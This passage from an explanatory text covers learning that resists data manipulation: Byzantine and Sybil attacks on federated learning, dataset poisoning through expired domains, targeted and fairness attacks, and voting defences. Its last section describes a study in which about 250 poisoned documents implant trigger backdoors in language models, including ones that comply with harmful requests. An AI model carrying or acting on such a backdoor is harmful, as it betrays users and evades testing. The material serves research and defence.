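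To calculate the scores, the algorithm has to check that the variance isn't too large on any of the 2ᵏ sets of outcomes. Kamath and colleagues replaced these checks with a single condition. They put the excess variances and covariances in a matrix and require that some diagonal matrix with a small sum of entries be at least as large in every direction. If we write each set as a list of +1s and −1s, the diagonal matrix assigns every list the same value, the sum of its entries, so a small sum limits the excess on all sets at once.

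They also found evidence that fast algorithms cannot avoid the factor √ln(1/α). They proved that any method that uses only approximate averages of the data needs more than polynomial resources to improve on this factor by more than a constant factor. Most known robust estimation techniques can be carried out this way.

If users don't trust the company, they can randomise each example before sending it. This is *local* privacy, and it combines much less well with robustness. According to *Robust Estimation of Discrete Distributions under Local Differential Privacy* (Chhor and Sentenac, 2022), it raises the error due to manipulation from order α/√m to order α√k/(θ√m), a tenfold increase when there are k = 100 outcomes and θ = 1. The total error exceeds the sum of the errors that manipulation and privacy would cause separately, because the added noise also makes false batches harder to recognise.

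### When most users are unreliable

If the share h of honest users is below one half, the learner again has to return a short list of answers. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025) studied this case for *linear regression* in *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments*. In linear regression, the learner predicts a number, such as how many seconds a user will spend reading a message, as a weighted sum of features.

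Batch size greatly affects computing time. With one example per user, the known algorithms take time of order d raised to a power that grows with 1/h, where d is now the number of features, and there is evidence that this is unavoidable. If each user supplies many more than d examples, the task is easy because any one honest batch is enough to find the weights.

An algorithm from 2023 needs on the order of 1/h examples per user and returns about 1/h² candidates. If honest answers contain random noise of size σ, the best candidate is within about σ/√(hm) of the true weights. Diakonikolas and colleagues give an algorithm that lets the company choose any constant c above zero. It needs on the order of h^(−c) examples per user, returns about 1/h candidates and has an error of order σ·h^(−c/2)/√m. It runs in polynomial time, but the number of users it needs grows rapidly as c shrinks. It also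 requires the features to have well-behaved higher moments, as Gaussian features do.

The algorithm improves its candidates in rounds:

1. For each batch, it multiplies every example's features by the number to be predicted and averages the results. If the features are suitably scaled, these averages centre on the true weights in honest batches.
2. It applies a list-decodable method for estimating averages, which gives about 1/h candidates. One of them removes at least half of the error.
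3. For each candidate, it subtracts the candidate's predictions from the data and repeats the process on what is left.
4. It discards candidates after each round, since the list would otherwise grow by a factor of 1/h every time. A candidate survives only if, on a large enough share of the batches, it predicts better than every candidate far away from it.

The smaller batches are mainly a theoretical advance. The formula for the batch size contains a factor of (6/c)², which is 144 when c is one half. Even with the best choice of c, and ignoring other constants and logarithms, the batch size is smaller than 1/h only when fewer than about one user in 5,000 is honest. Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that batches much smaller than log(1/h) would require more computing resources than their algorithm uses.

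## When honest sources differ or one party controls many

The guarantee for ten suppliers assumes that the honest ones all receive the same kind of mail and that the adversary controls fewer than half of the ten. Either assumption can fail, because a bank and a toy shop receive different mail and one person can open many accounts.

### An honest supplier that looks manipulated

Suppose eight of the ten suppliers receive only lottery messages and label them "spam". The other two, a bookkeeper and a law firm, receive only invoices, 10,000 each. The bookkeeper labels all of its invoices "legitimate", and the law firm labels all of its invoices "spam".

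The law firm is lying if list A is the target, and the bookkeeper is lying if list B is. In both cases, nine of the ten suppliers are honest and label their mail by the same rule, and the company receives exactly the same data. So the company can't learn which invoice supplier is honest by collecting more messages from either one.

A single deterministic filter must choose one label for invoices, so it may get every message from one honest supplier wrong. Invoices make up a ninth of the honest suppliers' mail, so the filter's average error across them is 11.1%, the same as the floor for a single stream. Knowing who sent each message doesn't help, because each supplier's messages are alike and 10,000 of them contain no more information than one. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes the same worst case, in which each participant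 holds many copies of a single data point.

Qiao used this construction to prove that no learner can guarantee a single hypothesis that is accurate for every honest source. The result holds for any class with VC dimension at least 2, even if only one source is manipulated.

The screening procedure would drop both invoice suppliers because the discrepancy between their mail and the lottery suppliers' mail is 100 points. The filter would then have no invoices to learn from, and the company would have discarded an honest supplier because its mail was unusual.

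### A separate filter for each supplier

The company can avoid the problem by giving each supplier its own filter. The bookkeeper's filter allows invoices and the law firm's blocks them. Whichever supplier is honest gets a correct filter, and the other gets a filter that matches the data it supplied.

Training each filter only on its own supplier's messages would take 100 times as much data for 100 suppliers as for one. Qiao showed that suppliers who share a target can still share most of the work. The learner repeats two steps:

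1. Find a rule that fits all the messages from at least 90% of the suppliers who don't yet have a filter.
2. Test the rule on new messages from every supplier without a filter, and give it to those for whom it works. This is very probably at least half of them.

Once more than a tenth of the remaining suppliers could be manipulated, the learner trains a separate filter for each one. If the number of suppliers N is at most proportional to the VC dimension, the learner needs on the order of αN + ln N times as much data in total as it would with one supplier. With 100 suppliers, five of them manipulated, and a VC dimension of 100, that is about ten times as much, ignoring constants.

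The αN part is unavoidable. Suppose that all honest suppliers except one receive only messages whose labels the company already knows. Each manipulated supplier imitates the remaining honest one, but labels its messages by a rule it made up. The company can't tell which of these αN + 1 suppliers is honest, so it has to learn a filter for each from scratch.

Separate filters help only if the people who supply the data are also the ones who use the filters. A company that sells one filter to the public still has to decide how that filter should treat invoices.

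### How much difference a guarantee can survive

Most honest suppliers differ less than the bookkeeper and the lottery recipients do. Suppose that any rule's true error rates on two honest suppliers' mail differ by at most g. To keep all the honest suppliers, the company must raise the screening threshold by g, which also lets a manipulated supplier deviate further without being screened out. Repeating the earlier calculation with the higher threshold adds 4αg to the bound on excess error, measured on the honest suppliers' average mail. If g is ten percentage points and one supplier in ten is manipulated, the bound rises by four points, and larger datasets don't reduce this increase.

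Researchers have studied such limits in more detail in distributed training, where participants keep their own data and help train a model over many rounds. In each round, every participant sends a server a *gradient*, which describes how small changes to the model's parameters would affect the loss on that participant's data. The server combines the gradients and adjusts the model. Computer scientists call a participant *Byzantine* if it may report anything. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) points out that a Byzantine participant can look just like an honest one with unusual data, so every guarantee has to assume some similarity among the honest participants.

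Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, measured this similarity with two numbers, G and B. If gᵢ is the gradient of honest participant i and g is the average over all honest participants, they require that, for every setting of the model,

average of ‖gᵢ − g‖² ≤ G² + B²‖g‖².

At the best common model, g is zero, so G limits the disagreement that remains there. B limits how fast the disagreement may grow away from that point. Allouah and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee any limit on the loss unless

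α < 1/(2 + B²).

This threshold is called the *breakdown point*. Below it, the model's loss can still exceed the best possible loss by at least

(1/8c) · αG² / (1 − (2 + B²)α),

where c measures how sharply the average loss curves around its minimum. For one manipulated participant in ten, the two formulas give:

| B² | Breakdown point | Factor multiplying G²/8c when α = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.125 |
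| 2 | 25% | 0.17 |
| 6 | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| 8 | 10% | no finite limit |

A small minority can do so much damage when the other participants' data barely favour one model over another. In the proof, a share α of the participants have data that favour one model, an equal share have data that favour a second, and the rest have data that weakly favour the second. Either of the two opposing groups could be Byzantine. If the first group is honest, the best model for the honest participants is close to the one that group favours, because the others' preference is so weak. The server therefore has to choose between two groups of equal size, as the company did when eight of its suppliers had no invoices. A larger B allows the others' preference to be weaker and the two models to be further apart.

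A version of gradient descent with robust averaging matches the lower bound on the loss up to a constant, although the known averaging methods break down at a somewhat smaller share of Byzantine participants. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Allouah and colleagues gave each of ten honest participants images of only one digit. All four robust averaging methods they tested failed when there were four or more Byzantine participants, which is more than a quarter of the total.

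Under some conditions, more data can bring the breakdown point back to one half. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) studies participants who fit a regression model and draw new examples in every round. In linear regression, the counterpart of B² then comes only from chance and shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the number of new examples each participant draws per round. With enough examples, training can cope with any manipulated share below one half.

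This is consistent with the lower bound because Toso and colleagues assume that every honest participant's inputs vary equally in all directions, which excludes participants whose data contain almost no information about the disputed question. The honest participants' true parameters may still differ, which leaves an error that more data doesn't remove. This error is roughly proportional to α times the average squared distance between those parameters.

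### Shared and separate models together

A middle course is to estimate a shared model and also adapt it to each source. Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026), in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, worked out the limits of this approach in July 2026. Suppose that source i has its own best parameters, at a distance of at most hᵢ from the shared ones, and that the root-mean-square distance over all sources is at most h. With d parameters, no method can guarantee an error in the shared parameters below the order of

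√(d/(Nm)) + √α·h + α/√m.

For a source's own parameters, the limit is of order

min{ √(d/(Nm)) + √α·h + hᵢ + α/√m, √(d/m) }.

The first term is the ordinary error from a finite amount of data, and the last is the effect of manipulation that remains even when all honest sources are alike. The middle term comes from differences among honest sources. An average squared distance of h² allows a share α of the sources to be h/√α away from the shared parameters while all the others are close to them. An adversary can imitate such a group. Including or excluding the group moves the average by about α · h/√α = √α·h, and the data don't show whether it should be included.

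With 100 sources of 10,000 examples each, 100 parameters, α = 10% and h = 0.1, the three terms are 0.01, 0.032 and 0.001, ignoring constants. The honest differences therefore matter far more than the manipulation does by itself. A source that trained alone would have an error of about 0.1. Joining would reduce that to about 0.063 if the source's own parameters are within 0.02 of the shared ones, but wouldn't help if they are 0.1 away.

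Tian and colleagues also proved that several popular methods can't reach the last term. These include procedures that give every source a suspicion score and drop those with the highest scores, a group in which Tian and colleagues include Konstantinov and colleagues' screening procedure. With many more parameters than sources, such procedures can have an error of order α√(d/m) instead of α/√m, even if all honest sources are identical. Tian and colleagues instead propose filtering the sources' gradients, much as Jain and Orlitsky's filter deletes users. The proposed method matches the limits up to logarithmic factors when each source has at least about d examples.

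They tested the method on smartphone recordings from 30 volunteers, treating each volunteer as one source. The task was to tell sitting from other activities. The method misclassified 2.1% of the recordings when no volunteers were manipulated, and 2.3% of the honest volunteers' recordings when a quarter were. Separate training gave an error of about 5.8% throughout, while the error from plain averaging rose from 3.7% to 14.9%. However, the manipulation was crude. It reversed the labels and shifted all the measurements by a large amount, which made the false sources easy to recognise.

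### What an adversary can do to any protocol

These limits concern average error. In *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (2019), Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed proved a bound for any outcome the adversary might want, such as a filter that blocks a particular customer's mail. The bound applies to every way of learning from several parties, whether or not their data come from the same distribution.

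If the outcome has probability μ without an attack, an adversary that controls a share α of the parties can raise it to

μ^(1−pα),

where p is the extent to which it may alter a controlled party's data. When p is 1, it can replace everything. With p = 1 and one supplier in ten, a probability of 1% rises to 1.6% and a probability of 10% to 12.6%. With four suppliers in ten, 1% becomes 6.3%. The adversary needs no false labels and no knowledge of messages that haven't arrived yet. It only has to choose, among messages that an honest supplier could have sent, those that make the outcome more likely.

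An earlier version, *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (2018), stated a larger effect in its theorem, that the attack reduces the probability of an accurate hypothesis by a share pα. This can't be true in general, because a protocol that ignores the data and always returns the correct rule would be immune. The 2019 bound avoids this problem because it leaves a probability of zero at zero.

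It is also compatible with the guarantee for similar suppliers. As their datasets grow, a large error becomes very unlikely without an attack, and raising a small probability to the power 0.9 still leaves it small. For example, one in a million becomes about four in a million. But if suppliers differ, a bad outcome may stay fairly likely no matter how many join, because only one or two may hold the mail that would prevent it.

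### One party with many accounts

So far the adversary's share of the sources has been fixed. If anyone can register as a supplier, the adversary can choose its share by registering under many false identities, which is known as a *Sybil attack*.

Suppose the nine honest suppliers again have similar mail and 10,000 messages each. With one manipulated supplier, screening guaranteed an error of at most 7.8%. If the adversary registers seven more accounts and fills each with 10,000 messages, its share of the messages rises to 47% and the guaranteed maximum error rises to 21.7%, although the company has as many honest messages as before. One more account, its ninth, brings the share to one half, and screening no longer guarantees any limit on the error.

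The adversary can corrupt the filter without adding any messages. Suppose every message contains exactly one of the 100 words, and the adversary spreads its 10,000 messages over ten accounts, all with reversed labels. The company now has 19 suppliers, and it keeps a supplier only if that supplier is close to at least nine of the other 18. Each honest supplier is close to only the eight other honest ones, so the company drops all nine. Each manipulated account is close to the other nine, because the adversary can make its accounts as similar as it likes, so the company keeps all ten. It then trains only on false labels, and its filter gets every message wrong. If the company had pooled all the data, the right labels would have outnumbered the wrong ones by nine to one, and ERM would have returned the target.

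Many robust methods for distributed training also need an estimate of how many participants are manipulated. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) showed in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* that the result can be arbitrarily bad if this estimate is too low. For example, a server might discard the ten highest and ten lowest of 100 reported values and average the rest. If eleven participants report absurdly high values, one of these remains and can move the average as far as the adversary wants.

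A high estimate is safer but makes the result less accurate. With f manipulated participants out of n and an estimate of f̂, the squared error of the combined report can be at least

f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

times the variance among the honest reports. With ten manipulated participants out of 100, this factor is 0.125 if the estimate is exactly right, 0.5 if the estimate is 30, and 1 if it is 45. If the honest participants are nearly identical, their variance is close to zero and even a very cautious estimate costs little. The more they differ, the more a company pays for protecting itself against false accounts.

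### Buying sources that others already trust

An adversary can also take over existing sources. Datasets of captioned images often contain only captions and web addresses, so whoever trains a model downloads the images from their original sites. When a site's domain expires, someone else can buy it and decide what appears at the old addresses, which the dataset still lists with the original captions.

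Nicholas Carlini and colleagues measured this risk in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). They found that many popular datasets included expired domains that anyone could buy. At 2022 prices, $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. They found no sign that anyone was already exploiting this.

A share of 0.01% hardly affects average accuracy, since the error floor for a single stream at that rate is also about 0.01%, but an attack on one particular prediction may need very few examples. The price is now out of date. A dataset's publisher can prevent this kind of takeover by storing a checksum of each image when collecting it, so that an image changed later fails the check. Checksums don't help if the adversary already owned the domain when the publisher collected the images.

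If a learner treats each domain as a source, the takeover also undermines trust based on past behaviour, because the domain may have supplied accurate images for years before it changed hands.

### What should count as one source

The company's 100,000 messages might come from ten suppliers, each with 1,000 accounts, over 100 days. It could treat suppliers, accounts or days as its sources. Which of these keeps α small depends on how the adversary gets in. Here are the shares of sources that contain manipulated messages, if every account sends ten messages on random days:

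| What the adversary controls | By supplier | By account | By day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000 accounts spread over all suppliers | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| The shared labelling system for five days | 100% | about 40% | 5% |

No choice works in every row. Accounts have the lowest maximum, but each supplies only ten messages, too few for screening. They are also the easiest to create, so the 10% in the table could become 60% within a week. A supplier with a signed contract is much harder to fake. Days can't be faked, but honest mail differs between weekdays and weekends and changes before holidays, so honest days may not be alike.

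A wrong choice can go unnoticed. If the manipulation reaches every source, the sources look alike and the screening procedure drops none of them, just as with clean data. In the invoice attack, each supplier would then send about 1,000 invoices with the right label and about 1,000 with the wrong one. The labels would conflict within each supplier's data instead of between suppliers, which is a clue to the manipulation. But honest disagreement about a newsletter produces the same pattern, so the conflict alone doesn't prove manipulation.

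If the sources are too small, the procedure also drops none, but the company can see this in advance from the threshold. If honest sources differ too much, the procedure drops many of them, and these often share a trait, such as an industry or a language. The company can check for this by asking a few of the dropped sources about their mail.

False accounts may show up as a sudden rise in the number of sources or as datasets that are more alike than chance would explain. A careful adversary can avoid both signs by registering accounts slowly and collecting separate mail for each one. The messages then don't reveal the common owner, so the company has to rely on other records, such as payment details. If these show that 1,000 of its 10,000 accounts belong to one customer, it can count them as a single source, which lowers the adversary's share from 10% to about 0.01%.

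## Attacks on one prediction or one group

The guarantees so far limit a filter's average error over all mail, but an adversary may care about only a few messages. For example, a competitor might want the filter to block one law firm's mail. If the firm sends 0.1% of all messages, a filter that blocks every one of them loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, and the company may never notice. Such a narrow attack also needs much less data, because the adversary can use all its manipulated examples to target those few messages.

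### When the adversary knows the message

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) works out how well a learner can protect single messages. In its model, the adversary sees the clean sample and the message the filter must label, then replaces up to a share η of the examples. The *targeted error* is the probability, over a random sample and a random message, that some permitted replacement makes the filter mislabel that message. The adversary can choose different replacements for each message, so no single filter has to make all of these mistakes.

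If some rule in the class fits the honest data perfectly, the lowest targeted error a learner can guarantee is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension. The lower bounds on average error, by contrast, were at most about 2η for every class.

The factor d comes from rare inputs. Suppose every message contains exactly one of the filter's 100 words, and the adversary may replace 100 of the 100,000 messages, so η is 0.1%. One word is common, and each of the other 99 occurs in about 50 messages. To raise the average error, the adversary can create ties for about four of the rare words, which together make up 0.2% of the mail. But if it knows the next message will contain "refund", it can reverse the labels of all 50 refund messages. The company then receives the same data as it would if the target gave refund messages the opposite label, so a learner that gets this word right on clean data now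 gets it wrong.

The same budget would have been enough for any of the other 98 rare words, so all 99 are vulnerable. Together they make up 4.95% of the mail. A learner that ignored the labels of rare words and guessed would, for some target list, be wrong about at least half of this mail. In general, each of d − 1 rare inputs can have a share of about η/2 and still be within the adversary's budget, so the vulnerable share grows in proportion to d. The proof by Hanneke and colleagues gives a lower bound of dη/32, up to a maximum of 1%.

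With a slightly larger budget, the adversary can change the prediction for any message it chooses. If all 100 words are equally common, each occurs in about 1,000 messages, and ERM follows the majority of the labels for each word. The adversary can therefore flip the prediction for any one word by relabelling 600 of the messages containing it, or 0.6% of the sample.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

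A learner can limit targeted attacks by letting each training example influence only a small part of the final decision. Suppose the adversary can replace ten of the 100,000 messages. The company divides the sample into 40 parts of 2,500 messages, trains a filter on each part and lets the 40 filters vote on every new message.

Ten replaced messages can affect at most ten filters. The vote can therefore go wrong only if at least ten of the 40 filters would have mislabelled the message even without an attack. On 2,500 clean messages, the one-inclusion graph algorithm has an expected error of at most d/2,501, or 4%, so on average at most 1.6 of the 40 filters are wrong about a random message. The probability that ten or more are wrong is at most 1.6/10, or 16%. (Correctly labelled additions could ruin this algorithm in an earlier example, but here they would reach only a few of its 40 copies.)

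With 4ηn parts for n examples, the same calculation gives a targeted error of at most about 16dη. Hanneke and colleagues split the data differently and proved a limit of 42dη, without trying to optimise the constant. Both limits are far above dη/32, so we know from the theory how the error grows, but not how large it is for a particular company.

The vote also shows how secure each individual prediction is. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) turned this into a practical method with certificates. It assigns each example to a part using a hash, a fixed calculation on the example itself, so adding or removing one example changes only one part and at most one vote.

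Suppose the company trains 250 filters, and for a new message 180 of them vote "legitimate" and 70 vote "spam". Ties count as "legitimate". Each addition or removal of a training example narrows the gap of 110 votes by at most two, so 55 changes can at worst produce a tie at 125 votes each, which leaves the label unchanged. A 56th change could reverse it. The certificate for this message therefore covers 55 additions or removals, but only 27 replacements, because each replacement removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different part.

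The certificate holds without any assumption about the honest mail, even if the adversary knows the message. But it guarantees only that the attack did not change the label, so the label may still be wrong.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits for training, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. The last column gives the largest number of additions or removals at which at least half of the test images were both correctly labelled and certified:

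| Training data | Parts | Accuracy without an attack | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |

With more parts, the adversary has to change more votes, but each model learns from fewer examples. Twenty images per model are enough for a useful vote on digits, but photographs require many more. The method does much better if the adversary can change only labels, because every model can then learn general features from all the images and needs only the labels from its own part. In this setting, a vote of 1,000 models on CIFAR-10 was 89.0% accurate and tolerated 392 changed labels.

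*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that no other method could tolerate many more changes. Under this conjecture, if the best learner needs s clean examples to get a prediction right, a method trained on n examples can tolerate only on the order of n/s manipulated ones. Voting among models trained with that learner would then be optimal up to a constant factor.

A company that knows its sources can split the data by source instead. With one part for each of the ten suppliers, a manipulated supplier controls only one vote, even if it sends 10,000 false messages. Splitting the data at random into 250 parts would put some of those messages in every part. For the word lists, training on 10,000 clean messages gives each honest supplier's filter an error of at most 0.76%, with 99% confidence for all nine together. The vote can be wrong only if at least four of these nine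 filters mislabel the same message, which happens for at most 1.7% of messages. Knowing the sources also protects single predictions, provided that the honest suppliers have similar mail.

### When honest people disagree

These limits assume that some rule fits the honest data perfectly. If people disagree about a newsletter, a deterministic learner becomes very easy to attack.

Suppose that half of all readers call the newsletter spam, and the company has 10,000 of their judgements. A filter that follows the majority switches its label at 5,000 "spam" judgements. The honest count varies by chance but is nearly always within 150 of that number. An adversary that can change 150 judgements and knows what the next reader thinks can push the count to whichever side makes the filter wrong. The filter then disagrees with almost every reader, whereas a coin toss would agree with half of them.

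Hanneke and colleagues proved that, for every deterministic learner, there is a distribution on which an adversary can raise the learner's error to about 2·OPT, where OPT is the error of the best rule. The share of examples the adversary must change shrinks roughly as 1/√n. They also gave a deterministic learner whose error is at most a constant times OPT, plus a term of order dη.

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that a randomised learner can do better. Such a learner can keep its excess error over the best rule to order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can guarantee less.

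The newsletter example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose η is 0.01% and the filter picks its switching point at random between 49% and 51%. The adversary can shift the observed share of "spam" judgements by only 0.01 percentage points. This changes the label only if the switching point lies that close to the observed share, which has a probability of at most about 1%, or √η. A wider range would make a change less likely but would cause more mistakes on newsletters that most readers clearly accept or reject. A range of about √η on either side of 50% balances these two effects. With d separate newsletters, the adversary can direct all its manipulation at the one that matters, so dη replaces η. For d = 100, the excess error is then of order 10%, compared with a total error of order 1% if a rule fits perfectly.

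The company doesn't have to keep its random choice secret. An adversary that sees the switching point can still succeed only if the honest share lies close to it, and neither the adversary nor the company controls readers' opinions. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that any guarantee against an adversary that can't see the learner's random choices is also achievable against one that can. Their general learner picks a rule at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with the rule's number of disagreements, so changing a few examples has little effect on the probabilities.

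Collecting more data from the same readers doesn't remove this limit. For every learner, some fixed distribution keeps the excess error at order √(dη) for infinitely many sample sizes.

### Attacks without false labels

An adversary can sometimes attack one prediction using only correct labels. Under *p-tampering*, it controls randomly chosen examples but must label them correctly. It can't stop the average error from approaching zero as the amount of data grows, but Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that it can increase an existing risk of error on a chosen message.

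The fast learner for word lists blocks every word it has never seen in a legitimate message. Suppose a harmless word, "escrow", occurs in one of every 100,000 messages. A clean sample of 100,000 messages has a 36.8% chance of missing the word, in which case the filter blocks the next message that contains it. If an adversary controls 10% of the sample and fills its share with genuine mail that doesn't contain "escrow", the chance rises to 40.7%. The adversary's messages are all real and correctly labeled, so the company would have little reason to object to any of them.

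The general result applies to every learner. If a deterministic learner mislabels a chosen message with probability μ on clean data, p-tampering at rate η can raise this probability to almost

μ / (1 − η(1 − μ)).

At a rate of 10%, a risk of 20% rises to 21.7%, and at a rate of 50% it rises to 33.3%. A risk of zero stays at zero, so the attack has less effect as the clean sample grows. With a million messages, the risk of missing "escrow" is 0.005% without the adversary and 0.012% with it.

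Correct labels offer less protection if the adversary can add as many messages as it likes after seeing the sample and the message to be classified. Suppose each rule in a class blocks exactly one sender. Each real message is equally likely to come from any of a million legitimate senders, and the sender that the target rule blocks never writes. A clean sample of 100,000 messages leaves about 90% of the legitimate senders unseen. If the next message comes from one of these, the adversary can add a correctly labelled message from every other legitimate sender. A learner that must return a rule from the class then can't tell which of the two remaining senders the target blocks and has to guess, so for some target it mislabels at least 45% of incoming real messages.

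Any rule the learner returns still has an average error of at most one in a million. This is consistent with the earlier result of Larsen and colleagues that correctly labelled additions barely weaken ERM, because their adversary doesn't know the test message. They note that the problem becomes much harder when the adversary does know it. In this example, a learner that could return any filter would avoid the attack by returning one that blocks nobody.

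### Treating a small group unfairly

An adversary can also target a group of people, rather than the average error or a single message. Suppose 5% of the company's mail comes from customers who write in Welsh. In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) asked how unfairly an adversary can make a classifier treat such a group under malicious noise.

One of their measures of unfairness is the gap in *demographic parity*, the difference between the shares of the two groups' messages that the filter lets through. They proved that, for some finite classes, an adversary can force any learner to return a filter whose gap exceeds that of the best filter by at least

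η / (2P(1 − P)(1 − η)),

up to a maximum of 100 percentage points, where P is the smaller group's share of the mail. This happens with a probability of at least one half, however much data the learner has. At a manipulation rate of 1%, the extra gap is 2 points for two equal groups, 11 points if the smaller group sends 5% of the mail, and 51 points if it sends 1%.

The proof adapts the argument with two targets, using two rare kinds of message, again called invoices and refunds. In one case, the invoices are legitimate mail in Welsh and the refund messages are spam in English. In the other, the two kinds swap roles. In each case, the adversary sends both kinds with the labels and languages they have in the other case, so the learner receives the same data in both.

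With 100,000 messages and a manipulation rate of 1%, each kind has about 500 honest messages and 500 false ones. A wrong guess blocks the legitimate Welsh messages and lets the English spam through. The 500 blocked Welsh messages are 0.5% of all mail but about 10% of the mail in Welsh, so the proportional damage is greater for smaller groups.

That attack also lowers the filter's accuracy by about one percentage point. Konstantinov and Lampert proved that an adversary can sometimes force unfairness without any loss of accuracy. The learner then returns a filter that is as accurate as any in the class but has an extra gap of at least η/(2P), or 10 points in this example. An accuracy test can't reveal the problem. If the company doesn't record its customers' language when it uses the filter, perhaps for privacy, the unfairness could last for years.

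The *equal opportunity* gap is the difference between the groups in how often their legitimate messages get through. The damage depends on the share of all mail that is both legitimate and from the smaller group. If this is 2%, a manipulation rate of 1% can add about 25 points to the gap. Konstantinov and Lampert also proved that these bounds are tight up to a constant factor. With enough data, a learner can match them to within such a factor by minimising its measured error plus a multiple of its measured unfairness.

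These limits apply to a single stream. With separate sources, the company can look for the suppliers that distort its measure of fairness, but it may not find them by discrepancy alone. If a supplier reverses only the recorded languages, every rule makes the same mistakes on that supplier's data as before, so the discrepancy between that supplier and an honest one is no larger than chance would produce.

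Iofinova and colleagues designed FLEA, their ranking filter, for this problem. FLEA measures the distance between two sources by adding three quantities: their discrepancy, the largest difference in measured unfairness for any rule, and the difference in the groups' shares of the data. The company can then train any fairness-aware learner on the sources that remain. In the earlier test with 51 sources, this ranking recovered most of the accuracy lost to manipulation.

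Comparing suppliers on fairness takes more data than comparing them on accuracy. A supplier with 10,000 messages has only about 500 in Welsh, so chance can shift the share of Welsh messages that a filter lets through by about two percentage points, compared with half a point for all 10,000. The third part of the distance could also harm the group that the method is meant to protect, because an honest supplier whose customers mostly write in Welsh looks unlike the others, and FLEA may drop it.

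### Hidden triggers in language models

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase, so tests on ordinary inputs can easily miss it. The adversary creates the backdoor by poisoning the training data and later activates it by putting the trigger in an input.

Language models first learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Earlier studies of pretraining backdoors assumed that the adversary controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous number of documents for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the adversary needs more documents as the training data grow, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic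 and the Alan Turing Institute.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter, a standard ratio, which came to about 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. For each combination of model size and amount of text, they trained models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, three times each, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. They measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50.

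The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up about one in every 620,000 training tokens.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo on data that included poisoned examples, which trained the models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For Llama, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even as the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well as before on standard tests.

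These results are consistent with the Kearns–Li limit, in which the damage depends on the manipulated share. That limit concerns average error on honest inputs, and the trigger almost never occurs in them. At a share of 0.00016%, an adversary can force an average error of only about 0.00016%, but a model within that limit can still fail every time someone uses the trigger.

The argument with two lists also explains why the number of manipulated documents matters more than their share of the data. To put invoices in dispute, the adversary had to match the number of honest invoices, which grows with the sample. But no honest document contains the trigger, so the adversary only has to supply enough examples for the model to learn the behaviour, and more clean text adds no evidence against it. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution by the extra text.

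In another experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The backdoor slowly faded when they continued training on clean text, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. Their backdoors were simple, and more complex behaviour might require more poisoned documents.

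Obtaining 250 documents is probably not an attacker's main difficulty. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one common pretraining dataset. That is more than a thousand times the share that was enough to attack the largest model.

Voting is a defence in principle. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that its certificates also cover backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data. But a certificate against 250 added documents requires at least 501 models, even if all of them agree. Each would receive about 520 million of the 260 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, not 13 billion.

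Splitting the text by website would require far fewer models if all the poisoned documents came from one site. They would then affect only one model, and with three models the other two could outvote it. An adversary could get around this by spreading the documents over many sites, and expired domains have been cheap to buy.
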